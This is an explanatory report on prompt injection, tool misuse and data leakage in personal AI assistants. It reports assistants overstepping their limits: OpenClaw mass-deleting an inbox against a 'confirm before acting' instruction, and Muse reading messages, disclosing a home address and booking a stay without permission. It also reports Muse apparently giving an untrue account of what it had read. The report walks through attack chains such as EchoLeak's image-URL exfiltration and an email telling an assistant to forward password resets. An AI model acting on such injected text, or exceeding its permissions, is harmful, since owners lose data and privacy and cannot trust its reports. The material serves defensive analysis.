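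Anthropic's later models improved further in most respects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, from October, largely matched Anthropic's best models against attackers who adapted their methods. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Most of its remaining weakness was in operating graphical programs, a common task for a personal assistant.

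According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 had a similar gap, with low failure rates for direct attacks and higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content (TechRepublic, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, 2026). Sol's indirect figure is more relevant to an assistant that reads its owner's mail. Neither Sol figure applies directly to dots, which OpenAI launched on a different model, GPT-6 Astra.

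Another outside benchmark, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, tests models from several companies on long workplace tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark in which attacks have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells AI risk assessment services, so it benefits commercially from a benchmark that finds weaknesses others miss.

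### Why the rates can't be ranked together

Claude Opus 5's results show how much a rate depends on the test. The first row below comes from The Decoder's report on Anthropic's July results, and the others from Anthropic's September system card.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, July, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September, within 15 attempts | 4.8% |
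| Graphical computer use, adaptive attacker, per attempt | 0.18% |
| Coding, adaptive attacker, per attempt | 2.68% |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker, per attempt | 90.93% |
| The same coding attack with injection checks on | 18.21% |
| Cowork browser test without safeguards, per attempt | 2.09% |
| Cowork browser test in auto mode, per attempt | 0% |

The attacker made the greatest difference to the success rate. Gray Swan trained two automated coding attackers on the same 40 scenarios it later used to test them. The second, which was trained for longer and on more varied attacks, had a success rate of 90.93%, compared with 2.68% for the first. Both were tested against the same model, Opus 5, so the higher rate doesn't mean the model had become less secure.

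A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. Between Anthropic's July and September results, Gray Swan's benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Opus 5's rate more than doubled, so comparing its September result with another model's July result would lead to the wrong conclusion.

The number of attempts matters because an attacker may need to succeed only once. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. In an older Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The actual rates were lower, probably because some scenarios were much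 harder to attack than others. Readers therefore can't reliably calculate the rate for a hundred attempts from a published rate for one.

A company could accurately report very different success rates for the same attempts, depending on whether it counts by attempt or by scenario. The weaker coding attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5, but it succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios (67.5%).

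Attack success rates also vary with the task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. In a graphical environment without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. A coding result is therefore a poor guide to how safely the same model could book a restaurant through a browser.

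Safeguards can change which model is being tested. Anthropic's software sends some requests that look like cybersecurity work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Gray Swan used its stronger coding attacker on Fable 5.1, 56.87% of attempts succeeded, but every success came from the older model's responses. The combined rate is more useful for judging the product, since its users would still face that risk, but much less useful for judging Fable 5.1 itself.

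Studies also define success differently. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent called the target skill, while Anthropic's browser test used a program to check whether each injection had achieved the attacker's aim. A valid ranking would need the same attacker, attempts, tasks, safeguards and definition of success for every product. Gray Swan's benchmark comes closest, but only for models tested on the same version of it.

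### Removing the weakness or reducing it

After every attack in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios failed against Opus 5, The Decoder suggested that the model might have solved prompt injection for browser agents. Comparisons between models on the same version of a test support some optimism. In the July version of Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. In the September version, it was 6.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1.

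Developers can also automate the search for weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack OpenAI's other models so that the company could find and fix vulnerabilities before release. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models scored too well on the common tests for those tests to show further improvement. If automated attackers improve as quickly as the models they test, developers may be able to find most practical attacks before malicious attackers do.

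OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Training reduces the risk, but models still don't strictly separate commands from other text. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against a fixed set of known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. Gray Swan's stronger coding attacker succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in each of the 40 scenarios, even with injection checks on.

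Anthropic replies that this attacker had unrealistic advantages. The attacker trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, whereas real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up and risk detection if they keep trying. This objection is fair for a private company system but weaker for a popular managed assistant, because an attacker can open an account, practise on the same product and send the victim only an attack that worked. An individual OpenClaw installation may be harder to practise against, since its owner chooses the model and settings, but it may also have fewer defences.

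An assistant can score zero on an injection test and still be vulnerable. Even if the 110 scenarios in the Cowork test were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be statistically consistent with up to about 2.7% of such scenarios being vulnerable. They were not a random sample, because Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An outside firm tested Claude Code's auto mode for Anthropic and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%, but the researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of trials. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) explains that Rehberger's attack never told the model to do anything harmful, so a defence that looks for suspicious instructions could easily miss it.

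A low success rate can also produce many victims when an attack costs almost nothing to repeat. If an email succeeded against one assistant in a thousand, sending it to a million assistants would compromise about a thousand.

Published evidence suggests that developers have greatly reduced assistants' vulnerability to injected instructions, but not that they have eliminated it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes defences against prompt injection and memory poisoning as ongoing work. It also recommends controls that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as sandboxes and limited access. These can completely prevent some consequences of an injection even when the model follows it. For example, an assistant that has no way to send information out cannot forward a bank statement.

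## Tool misuse and actions beyond the user's permission

An owner usually grants a permission with one task in mind, but the permission covers every action of the same type. An assistant allowed to email a restaurant's address to a dinner guest can also email a bank statement to a stranger. The mail service checks whether the assistant may send from the account, but it can't check whether the owner wanted the message sent, so a tool can work as designed and still do something the owner did not permit.

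### Attackers, misread requests and excess access

Suppose an owner asks an assistant to clear out old newsletters, and it deletes a year of tax receipts. An attacker may have steered it, perhaps with an email that describes the receipts as junk. Or the assistant may have misread the request, because the same shops sent both the newsletters and the receipts. In either case, the owner may also have given it more access than the task needed, such as permission to delete messages permanently when it only needed to move them to another folder.

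An unneeded permission leads to an incident only when an attack or a mistake makes use of it, which may be years after it was granted. But owners and providers can remove excess access without relying on the model's judgement. If the assistant had only been able to move messages, not delete them, the receipts would have survived both the attack and the misunderstanding.

In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, a user asks an agent to "Plan my day efficiently", and it cancels doctor's appointments and family events to make the day more productive. The agent misreads the request, which doesn't define efficiency or rule out cancelling anything. Reducing the agent's access would not help much, because it needs permission to edit the calendar for this task.

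Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* (2026) relates one user's account of asking Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a bad price and gave the buyer the user's home address. The buyer drove half an hour to collect the keyboard but left without it, because Muse had not told the user about the visit. Selling a used item often involves agreeing a price and giving out an address, so these steps may have fallen within the literal request, but most people would still expect to be asked about both.

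### Capability-intent mismatch, inherited authority and chained calls

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, Microsoft, 2026) examines how an agent's access creates risk even when the surrounding software has no flaws. The paper assumes that agents are "benign but fallible" and that attackers can influence them only through untrusted input. On this view, risk arises when an agent has more authority than its task requires and uses it through its tools. The examples come from cloud and coding agents, but the same problems can affect personal assistants.

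A **capability-intent mismatch** occurs when an agent's tools can do more than their intended purpose requires. In Goel's example, a coding agent with command-line access changes files outside the code it is reviewing, or reads sensitive data. Goel attributes such mismatches to broad tools and to the way people deploy agents. A mailbox connector has the same problem if it must read everything or nothing, because an owner who wants help with one invoice has to expose every message.

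Agents also inherit authority from the environment in which they run, including stored credentials and network access. Goel uses the term **ambient authority leakage** for cases where this authority spreads through the agent's tool calls. For example, an agent running in a container that holds Amazon cloud credentials might use them to open the owner's cloud storage while processing untrusted code. The people who set up the agent may never have meant it to use that storage, but any command it runs can use the credentials. A personal assistant similarly inherits authority when it uses a browser that is still logged in to a shop or bank. A list of the assistant's tools and connectors would not show that access.

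**Composition and chaining risks** come from combinations of calls that are individually harmless. Goel describes an agent that reads a file, processes the contents and writes the result. An attacker who controls the first file can use this sequence to write any files they choose. The keyboard sale involved a simpler chain and no attacker. Looking up the owner's address and replying to a buyer are each harmless, but together they gave a stranger the address. An owner who approves each call separately could easily miss this, so Goel recommends enforcing a policy across the whole sequence as well as checking individual operations.

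Goel tested these risks on an agent built with GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model. The agent could read and write files, run commands, make web requests and start a pipeline (an automated series of software tasks). Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times with a defence and ten times without, and counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond its intended task.

| What the agent did | Unsafe runs, no defence | Defence | Unsafe runs, with defence |
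|---|---|---|---|
| Used the command line when file tools were enough | 4 of 10 | Allow only listed tools | 0 of 10 |
| Followed instructions injected into files | 9 of 10 | Filter the content | 5 of 10 |
| Read secrets stored in its environment | 10 of 10 | Remove the secrets | 0 of 10 |
| Ran pipeline scripts that sent secrets out | 10 of 10 | Check actions against a policy | 0 of 10 |

Removing access worked better than filtering text. This is partly true by definition, since an agent can't use a command line it no longer has or read a secret that is no longer there. A filter has to recognise the attacker's instruction, and Goel found that this was difficult when the instruction was part of material the agent needed for its task. The filter also added almost 54 minutes to the recorded running time, because the agent kept trying to work around the missing content. Restricting the tools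 reduced the number of runs in which the agent completed its task from seven to six.

The word "unsafe" covers a wide range of behaviour here. The agent exceeded its task in four of the command-line runs, but none of the command-line runs exposed a secret. Each test also had only ten runs, so even zero unsafe runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 26%. Goel presents the experiment as an illustration, not an estimate of how often these problems occur in real products.

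### The deletion of Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 OpenClaw began mass-deleting email belonging to Summer Yue, an AI safety director at Meta. According to KrebsOnSecurity, Yue had told it to "confirm before acting", but it was able to delete messages and did so without confirmation. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the Mac mini to end the deletions. OpenClaw's developers do not appear to have replied publicly.

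Yue mentions no attacker, and the instruction was hard to misread, but it was only text for the model to process. In a comparison from the same month, Trend Micro found that OpenClaw had no mandatory approval step, so nothing else in the software would have held a deletion until Yue agreed. The model's failure to follow the instruction would have done much less damage if the mailbox connection had not allowed deletion, or if ordinary software had required confirmation.

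The incident also shows why it is useful to be able to stop an assistant remotely. OpenAI lets the owner of a dot pause it at any time, but pausing helps only if the owner notices the problem early. An assistant can delete many messages in the time it takes a person to read a notification, so it still needs a limit on what it may delete.

### Muse and Jason Aten's messages

In September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, was messaging a podcast co-host about the new iPhones. Moments later, Muse sent him a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to do the research. It also pointed out a message from his editor about a Monday deadline. Aten had not asked for any of this and remembered refusing Muse access to his messages, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*.

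Heer (2026) reports in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* that Meta disputed that Muse had read the messages without consent. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said Muse needs two permissions to read them: Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that lets a program read protected files, and Muse's own Messages connector. Aten replied that he had declined the connector but afterwards found it enabled in the settings. He also suggested that he had turned Full Disk Access on and later off, although Heer found his account confusing.

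Two independent developers tested part of Meta's explanation. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) added code to another Mac app to try to read the Messages database, and macOS blocked the attempt. Reece also tried to reach the database through a second program that had Full Disk Access, but this triggered a permission request that Aten would have noticed. Jeff Johnson, whose tests Heer describes, concluded that if Muse had uploaded the database, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. These tests support Meta's claim about the Mac setting, but they don't explain why the Messages connector was on.

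When Aten asked Muse how it knew what the messages contained, it replied that it had seen notification previews and had not been reading his texts, according to a Verge report quoted in *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026). Reece thinks Muse hallucinated, or made up, this answer. A language model can produce a plausible account of its own actions without consulting any record of them, so Muse's answer is weak evidence of what it did.

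### Permissions granted for another purpose

In November, Reuters reported on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse, Meta's AI agent (Paul, 2026, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*). One employee said Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although she had not given it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had default permission to read notifications on Android phones.

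Reuters then worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit, to see whether Muse could read Signal messages on request. On an Android phone, it read them through the notification permission. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. In both cases, Muse bypassed Meta's connector system and used permissions from its initial setup. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

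Signal's encryption protects messages as they travel between devices, but software that can read the screen or notifications can still see them. Muse's access closely fits Goel's idea of inherited authority. An owner who hasn't connected Signal to Muse may reasonably think Muse can't read their messages, even though a broader permission on the device still allows it to.

Meta called the examples "isolated incidents". Its spokesperson told Paul that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant, and that many of the reported messages were hallucinations that Meta had already addressed. Hallucination can't explain how Muse retrieved Signal messages in the Reuters tests. An owner may also have accepted a notification permission during setup without deciding to let Muse read private conversations. The employee found that the permission was on by default, which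 makes it hard to defend the claim that people grant it explicitly.

The posts suggest why Muse contacts people who haven't asked it for anything. According to *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026), a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions. The employee was explaining why Muse seemed to invent messages, but the same prompts could also lead it to search real messages for something to mention. An assistant that looks for ways to be useful may use any access it has, even when no task requires it.

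The reports do not settle what happened to Aten, but they show that software on a Mac can read a conversation without opening the database that stores it. The developers' database tests did not address this possibility. Apple responded to the wider problem by promising, in a statement that Heer reproduces, that users would be able to grant Full Disk Access only through "very explicit user action". In November, it also gave Mac users more control over how agents use their data.

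### Which actions the owner can undo

The damage from an unpermitted action depends partly on whether the user can reverse it. The table below lists four common actions and shows how earlier comparisons, taxonomies and product rules treat them.

| Action | Can the owner undo it? | How published sources treat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Drafting** a message | Yes, by discarding the draft | The product comparisons do not single it out as a high risk |
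| **Sending** a message | Rarely, once it has arrived | Gariuolo and Vosseler cite an email to the wrong person as a possible irreversible mistake; ChatGPT agent needed approval at launch |
| **Deleting** data | Often, if the service keeps deleted items or the owner has a backup | Gariuolo and Vosseler cite deleted files as another irreversible mistake; OWASP gives the deletion of valuable data as an example of tool misuse; Claude Cowork asks before deleting files |
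| **Paying** | Sometimes, through a refund or a dispute | Trend Micro warns that an attacker could reach payment apps connected to OpenClaw; ChatGPT agent needed approval for purchases at launch |

None of these sources ranks all four actions on one scale. Goel recommends human approval for "high-risk operations" but doesn't list them, so each developer has to decide where to require it. Trend Micro's framework comes closest, placing the delegation of financial actions a level above that of basic ones. But an action that requires more trust isn't always harder to reverse. For example, a bank may refund a mistaken card payment, but the keyboard seller can't undo the disclosure of a home address to the buyer.

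The details of a transaction can matter more than its type. Constantin reports one Meta employee's claim that Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. The same booking with free cancellation would have been a minor nuisance. Muse's single-use card numbers limit what a thief could do with a stolen number, but don't reverse a purchase Muse has already made.

Messages can also commit their sender to something. When Muse agreed to a price for the keyboard, it used a messaging tool to make a financial decision. An approval rule that covers payments but not messages would not have applied. Having the assistant draft messages instead of sending them is much safer, because the owner can still change the price or remove the address before anyone else sees it. But someone has to read the drafts, which takes up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

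### Whether errors without an attacker are security problems

Ghosh and colleagues define security as protection against adversarial compromise. They use safety as a broader term for preventing unacceptable outcomes, whether deliberate or accidental, including "benign errors." Under these definitions, cancelling a doctor's appointment because of an ambiguous request is a safety failure. If an attacker's hidden instruction caused the same cancellation, it would be a security failure as well. Ghosh and colleagues still use the two terms interchangeably, because both kinds of failure can harm the user.

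Other sources include risks that don't involve an attacker. OWASP's definition of tool misuse covers unsafe or unintended use of a legitimate tool, which fits the deletion of Yue's inbox. Goel counts a well-meaning agent's mistakes as security risks if the agent has more authority than it needs. Kim and colleagues' survey has a separate category for model mistakes, though its taxonomy mainly covers attacks.

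It makes sense to measure attacks and errors separately, because attackers look for the inputs most likely to cause harm and can repeat whatever works, while mistakes arise from ordinary use. An assistant that rarely misreads its owner could still be easy to hijack, so a low error rate is weak evidence that it resists attack. Some of the remedies also differ. Asking the owner what "efficiently" means could prevent the calendar mistake, but it would not stop the assistant from following an instruction hidden in a web page.

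But leaving errors out of security altogether would hide useful evidence. Yue lost control of the mailbox as an attacker's victim might, and the same limit on deletion would have helped in both situations. The Signal tests also revealed access that an attacker who steered Muse might be able to use. Of the incidents above, Yue's and Aten's are easier to justify calling security incidents, because both say the assistant crossed a limit they had set. A bad price for a keyboard crossed no stated limit and looks more like poor judgement.

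Classifying an incident by its cause also requires a reliable record of what the assistant read and did. Goel recommends logging every tool call and agent decision so that people can investigate afterwards. Without such a log, even the owner may be unable to tell an attack from a mistake. Reece found it very hard to work out what had gone wrong on Aten's Mac.

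## Data leakage

An attacker can steal private information through an assistant, but information can also leak when nobody is attacking. An assistant may tell a restaurant more than it needs to know, or the provider's software may expose a conversation to people the user never meant to share it with. Training a model to ignore injected instructions helps only against theft.

### The lethal trifecta

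Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three features that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant:

- **Access to private data**, which is often the reason for connecting a tool in the first place.
- **Exposure to untrusted content**, meaning any way for text or images that an attacker controls to reach the model.
- **The ability to communicate externally** in a way that could carry data out.

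An attacker can steal data through an assistant that reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and can send information outside. The attacker puts an instruction in the untrusted content, and the assistant follows it by sending out the private data. This kind of theft fails if the assistant lacks any one of these three capabilities.

An ordinary mail assistant can read private messages, receives text from anyone who knows the address, and can send mail. Willison's example of an attack is an email that asks the assistant to forward its owner's password reset messages to the attacker and then delete them. The attacker could use those messages to get into other accounts, even though the assistant never had their passwords. Because the messages are deleted, the owner might not notice for some time.

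Removing an assistant's permission to send mail does not necessarily stop it from leaking data. Loading an image or calling another online service sends a request to an outside computer, and that request can contain stolen data. A link can do the same if the owner clicks it. An assistant with read-only access to a mailbox and a working web browser may therefore still have the whole trifecta.

An owner could remove any of the three features, but would lose some of the reason for having a mail assistant.

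| Feature removed | One way to remove it | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Give the assistant a separate, nearly empty mailbox | It can't find an old invoice or answer questions about past messages |
| Untrusted content | Let it read only mail the owner wrote | It can't summarise the inbox or reply to anyone |
| External communication | Let it write drafts only, with no web access, remote images or clickable links | The owner has to send every message and look things up on the web |

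A looser version of the second restriction would allow mail from approved senders. This would keep out most strangers, but a friend can forward a stranger's text, and an attacker can break into a friend's account. Limiting the assistant to drafts is probably the least inconvenient restriction for most people, since the assistant still does the reading and writing.

Willison also quotes a rule from research on agent design: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. A mail assistant that followed this rule could send messages freely until it opened one from outside, and would then need its owner's approval to send more. But most mail tasks begin with reading mail, so the assistant would need approval much of the time. The rule would also have to cover any notes from outside mail in the assistant's persistent memory.

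The most resistant models withstand nearly all the attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark, so Willison's June 2025 statement that an attacker could "easily trick" an agent with all three features is out of date for them. But his argument still holds if attacks succeed only occasionally. He distrusts products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security, where attackers can keep trying.

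### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's email, chats and documents. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security published EchoLeak, a way to steal data through Copilot. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a "zero-click" vulnerability, because a specially crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything.

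The attack began when someone outside the organisation emailed an employee, who did not have to open the message. When the employee later asked Copilot a question on a related subject, Copilot's software could retrieve the attacker's email along with genuine documents and pass them all to the model.

Copilot could draw on material the employee was allowed to see, including other mail, chats and stored files. The attacker needed no account in the organisation because Copilot searched with the employee's access.

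The injected text led Copilot to include an image in its answer, with private information in the image's web address. The employee's browser would then request the image automatically and send the information with the request. Microsoft restricted which sites could supply images, but Aim Security found a route through Microsoft services that the restrictions allowed.

Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The company said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that such a theft was possible in a widely used product, but not that criminals had carried one out.

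The inbox supplied two parts of the trifecta, private data and untrusted content, and the image supplied the third, a way to send data out. Willison lists more than a dozen similar flaws in other products and observes that vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route the data took out. This fix is sound because it works even when the model follows the attacker's instruction. But the assistant still reads private data and untrusted text together, so the next route that someone finds will put the data at risk again.

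A vendor can block the routes by which data can leak only in software it controls. Willison warns that people who combine tools from different sources lose this protection, because one tool may read private files while another can post to the web. This applies most to OpenClaw, whose owner can install many skills from unrelated developers. Muse's Sentinel gives Meta one place to inspect outgoing requests, including those from connectors that Muse writes.

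### Sharing too much without an attacker

Muse leaked private information during an ordinary sale when it gave its user's home address to a keyboard buyer. Access permissions can't easily prevent such a leak, because the assistant may need the address for a delivery an hour later. Whether sharing the information is appropriate depends on who receives it and why.

Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, published on 5 October 2026, approaches data leakage through contextual integrity. Helen Nissenbaum, a privacy scholar and co-author of the report, developed this theory, which holds that information should move according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A patient expects a pharmacist, but not a restaurant, to know about a prescription.

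The Korea Daily's *Agent AI Security* (2026) relays an example from the report in which an assistant tells a restaurant about its user's food restrictions and a pharmacy about the user's medication schedule. Anyone who sees both messages could work out the user's medical condition, although the assistant never disclosed a diagnosis. The user might have approved both messages even after reading them carefully, because the leak comes from combining them, as in Goel's chained tool calls.

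The Korea Daily connects the warning to Meta's Muse, but the restaurant and pharmacy examples are hypothetical, and Google's report is not a test of Muse or any other product. According to PyTorchKR's Korean-language outline (2026), the 116-page report came out of a workshop Google held in New York in November 2025. It sets out 51 open problems and contains no performance figures. It also proposes a "contextual policy engine", a component that would check each of an agent's actions against the norms of the situation before it ran. Google sells its own assistant, Gemini Spark, so it has little to gain from exaggerating these problems.

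In the pharmacy example, the software would need a record of what the assistant had already told other people, perhaps weeks earlier, so checking one message at a time would not be enough. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research, concludes that there is still no way to write a privacy policy for an agent's whole workflow and guarantee that it is enforced throughout. For example, a rule that health details may go only to a doctor or pharmacist would have to apply to the original email, the assistant's summary of it, any note in memory and every later message based on that note.

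Researchers are still working out how to measure such leaks, so buyers do not yet have a common figure for comparing how much different assistants disclose by mistake. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark for latent privacy risks across sessions, and *AgentPrivArena* (2026) is about audits of real-world agents. MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, has drafted a list of 25 privacy risks in five domains and a six-stage chain for grading incidents. *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the consortium aims to have benchmarks based on the draft in 2027.

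### Shared Muse conversations

Muse let users share a conversation as a web page that anyone with the link could open without logging in. In October 2026 the security firm Claroc reported finding thousands of these links in public records, and Meta suspended the feature.

The flaw was that Muse put a descriptive title and a long random identifier in each shared link's hostname, the first part of the web address. Before a browser can open a page, it has to look up the hostname in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, and some companies record these lookups and make them searchable. Opening a shared link could therefore add everything needed to reconstruct it to those records, where others could find it even though the identifier was too long to guess. Putting the identifier later in the address would have kept it out of the records, because DNS lookups do not include that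 part.

TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) reports that Claroc found more than 6,800 hostnames and inspected a few hundred of the pages. Most were unremarkable, but others included a small-business owner's loan application, a revenue review marked for a company's chief executive, a property investor's mortgages and income, and notes for a confidential recruitment call with an AI lab.

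Some coverage makes the exposure sound larger than Claroc established. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* that the researchers could access pages from over 6,800 links, which a reader could mistake for 6,800 private conversations. Claroc did not contact the people involved, so some may have been happy for anyone to read their pages. The firm found no evidence of misuse but could not rule out that someone else had found the links first.

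Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that sharing creates a page "that can be accessed by those with the link", and that Meta was considering changes to how people could discover the links. These users had chosen to share, but someone who sent a loan application to an accountant meant it for one reader and could not have known that the accountant's browser would help publish the link.

Suspending the feature only partly undid the exposure. When Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026) appeared on 21 October, 40 tested pages no longer opened, but their addresses were still on record. The addresses contain the titles, so a stranger may still learn what some of the conversations were about.

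Anthropic handles sharing more cautiously in Claude. By default, users invite specific people by email, according to Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people*, and public links are a separate option. Shared chats leave out attached files and raw connector data, but they include Claude's replies, so a reply that summarises a bank statement can still reveal its contents.

Claude's public links also carry some risk. *Claude Shared Chats on Google?*, a blog post by the vendor Aident, relays a July 2026 Axios report that some publicly shared Claude artifacts, the documents and small apps Claude creates, still appeared in Google's results. Axios did not find the chats it looked for. Anthropic replied that search engines can discover a public link after someone posts it where their software can reach it. With Muse, opening the link was enough for search engines to discover it.

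### Secrets in error messages and logs

Logs create another copy of whatever an assistant handles. The complete record that investigators need may contain the owner's messages, addresses and passwords.

When a connector fails, it may return an error message that repeats the whole request, including the secret key that gives access to the account. The assistant's software adds the error to the model's input, as it would any other tool result. The model might then quote the key in a reply, save it in memory or include it in a message to the connector's support staff. The log also keeps a copy, and people who shouldn't have the key can often read the log. This is why Wang and colleagues count a leak even when planted private information appears only in the recorded result of a tool call.

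One remedy is to redact sensitive details before the software stores a record. According to Qi and colleagues, a trustworthy agent's logs are redacted and contain minimal personal information. But redaction makes investigations harder. If an assistant emailed a tax return to the wrong person, a log without names and addresses might not show who received it.

Keeping secrets away from the agent avoids this trade-off, as Goel did by removing them from the agent's environment. Muse's agent never sees the real credentials for connected services, so an error inside its runtime cell should not reveal a real password, but the error could still include part of a private message. Sheasha states that Muse sends limited data out of the owner's virtual machine for telemetry, the technical reports developers use to monitor software.

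### People who never used the assistant

A user's mailbox also contains other people's private information. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined Muse's internal instructions, which users can read through its file browser. The instructions require Muse to make hourly updates to its pages about its user and the people mentioned in the chats, messages and emails it has read. These pages record how the user met each person, what interests they share and what they have argued about, as well as "tensions and alliances" within the group. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) reports similar findings by WIRED.

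Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. Its spokesperson said that Muse remembers what matters to its user, "including information about others that you choose to share", so that it can be helpful. The company says it does not share this data with its advertising system or with other people's Muse agents.

Meta can reasonably argue that an assistant needs to know something about its user's friends. Muse cannot plan a dinner around a guest's allergy unless it has a record of it, and people have long kept information about their friends in address books and old letters. The Associated Press makes the general point in the title of *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026).

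Meta's answer is weak because it leaves the choice entirely to the user. Someone who connects a mailbox shares years of messages from hundreds of people at once, without making a decision about each person. Those people have no account where they can see their page, correct it or ask Muse to forget it. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports that they have no way to opt out.

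The pages also differ from an old inbox because they combine scattered remarks into one description and add inferences. In an inbox, a colleague's complaint, a cousin's divorce and a friend's debts might be spread across thousands of emails that nobody would read in full. An attacker who reached Muse's files could find these details already organised by person. Errors would also be harder to correct, because the person described would probably never learn of them.

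Two privacy groups have criticised this shift. In the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Tech Companies Are Trying to Shift the Entire Concept of Privacy (Again)*, Klosowski (2026) writes that privacy has always been "a team sport", but that new products let strangers, colleagues, friends and family affect more of a person's privacy. In EPIC's *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, Calli Schroeder warns that the word "agent" may wrongly suggest a duty to work in the user's best interest. If an assistant doesn't have that duty to its user, it presumably doesn't have one to the user's contacts either.

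Some information leaves a user's virtual machine to improve the product. Muse's instructions describe agents that "teach each other through shared lessons" after the agents themselves remove names and other identifying details. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve Muse as a whole and does not pass them directly from one machine to another. A lesson about the best hour for reminders would reveal little, but a detailed lesson about handling a family quarrel could identify the family even without names.

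### What the products keep and what deletion removes

The assistants keep different kinds of information between tasks. Most of the details below come from the assistants' makers, but the research site Failure First described OpenClaw's memory and The Next Web reported on Claude's.

| Product | Kept between tasks | Where the product works or stores data |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenClaw** | The owner's profile, operating rules and long-term memory | The owner's machine; an outside model's provider also receives the text it processes |
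| **ChatGPT agent**, at launch | Cookies that could keep it logged in to websites; ChatGPT's memory was off | A virtual computer in the cloud |
| **Dots** | Context from ChatGPT's memory | A cloud computer for each dot |
| **Muse** | The owner's data, credentials for connected services, and pages on the owner and their contacts | The owner's virtual machine in Meta's cloud; limited data leaves it to run the model and for telemetry |
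| **Claude Cowork** | A memory shared with Claude's chat, by default on consumer plans | The cloud by default; the desktop version can use local files |

Some data is easy to delete. A user of ChatGPT agent could clear its cookies, and an OpenClaw owner can delete the memory files from their own computer. But the owner cannot take back text that the assistant has already sent to a model provider or another person.

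Muse's owner can tell it to forget something, which Meta cites as evidence that people stay in control. TIME found that the request does not necessarily erase the message in which the owner first shared the information. Muse's internal instructions also prohibit it from mentioning that the original may still be visible. An owner who asks Muse to forget a diagnosis could therefore believe it is gone and later export the conversation that contains it. Telling owners what remains would take Meta little effort and would let them delete it by other means, where those exist.

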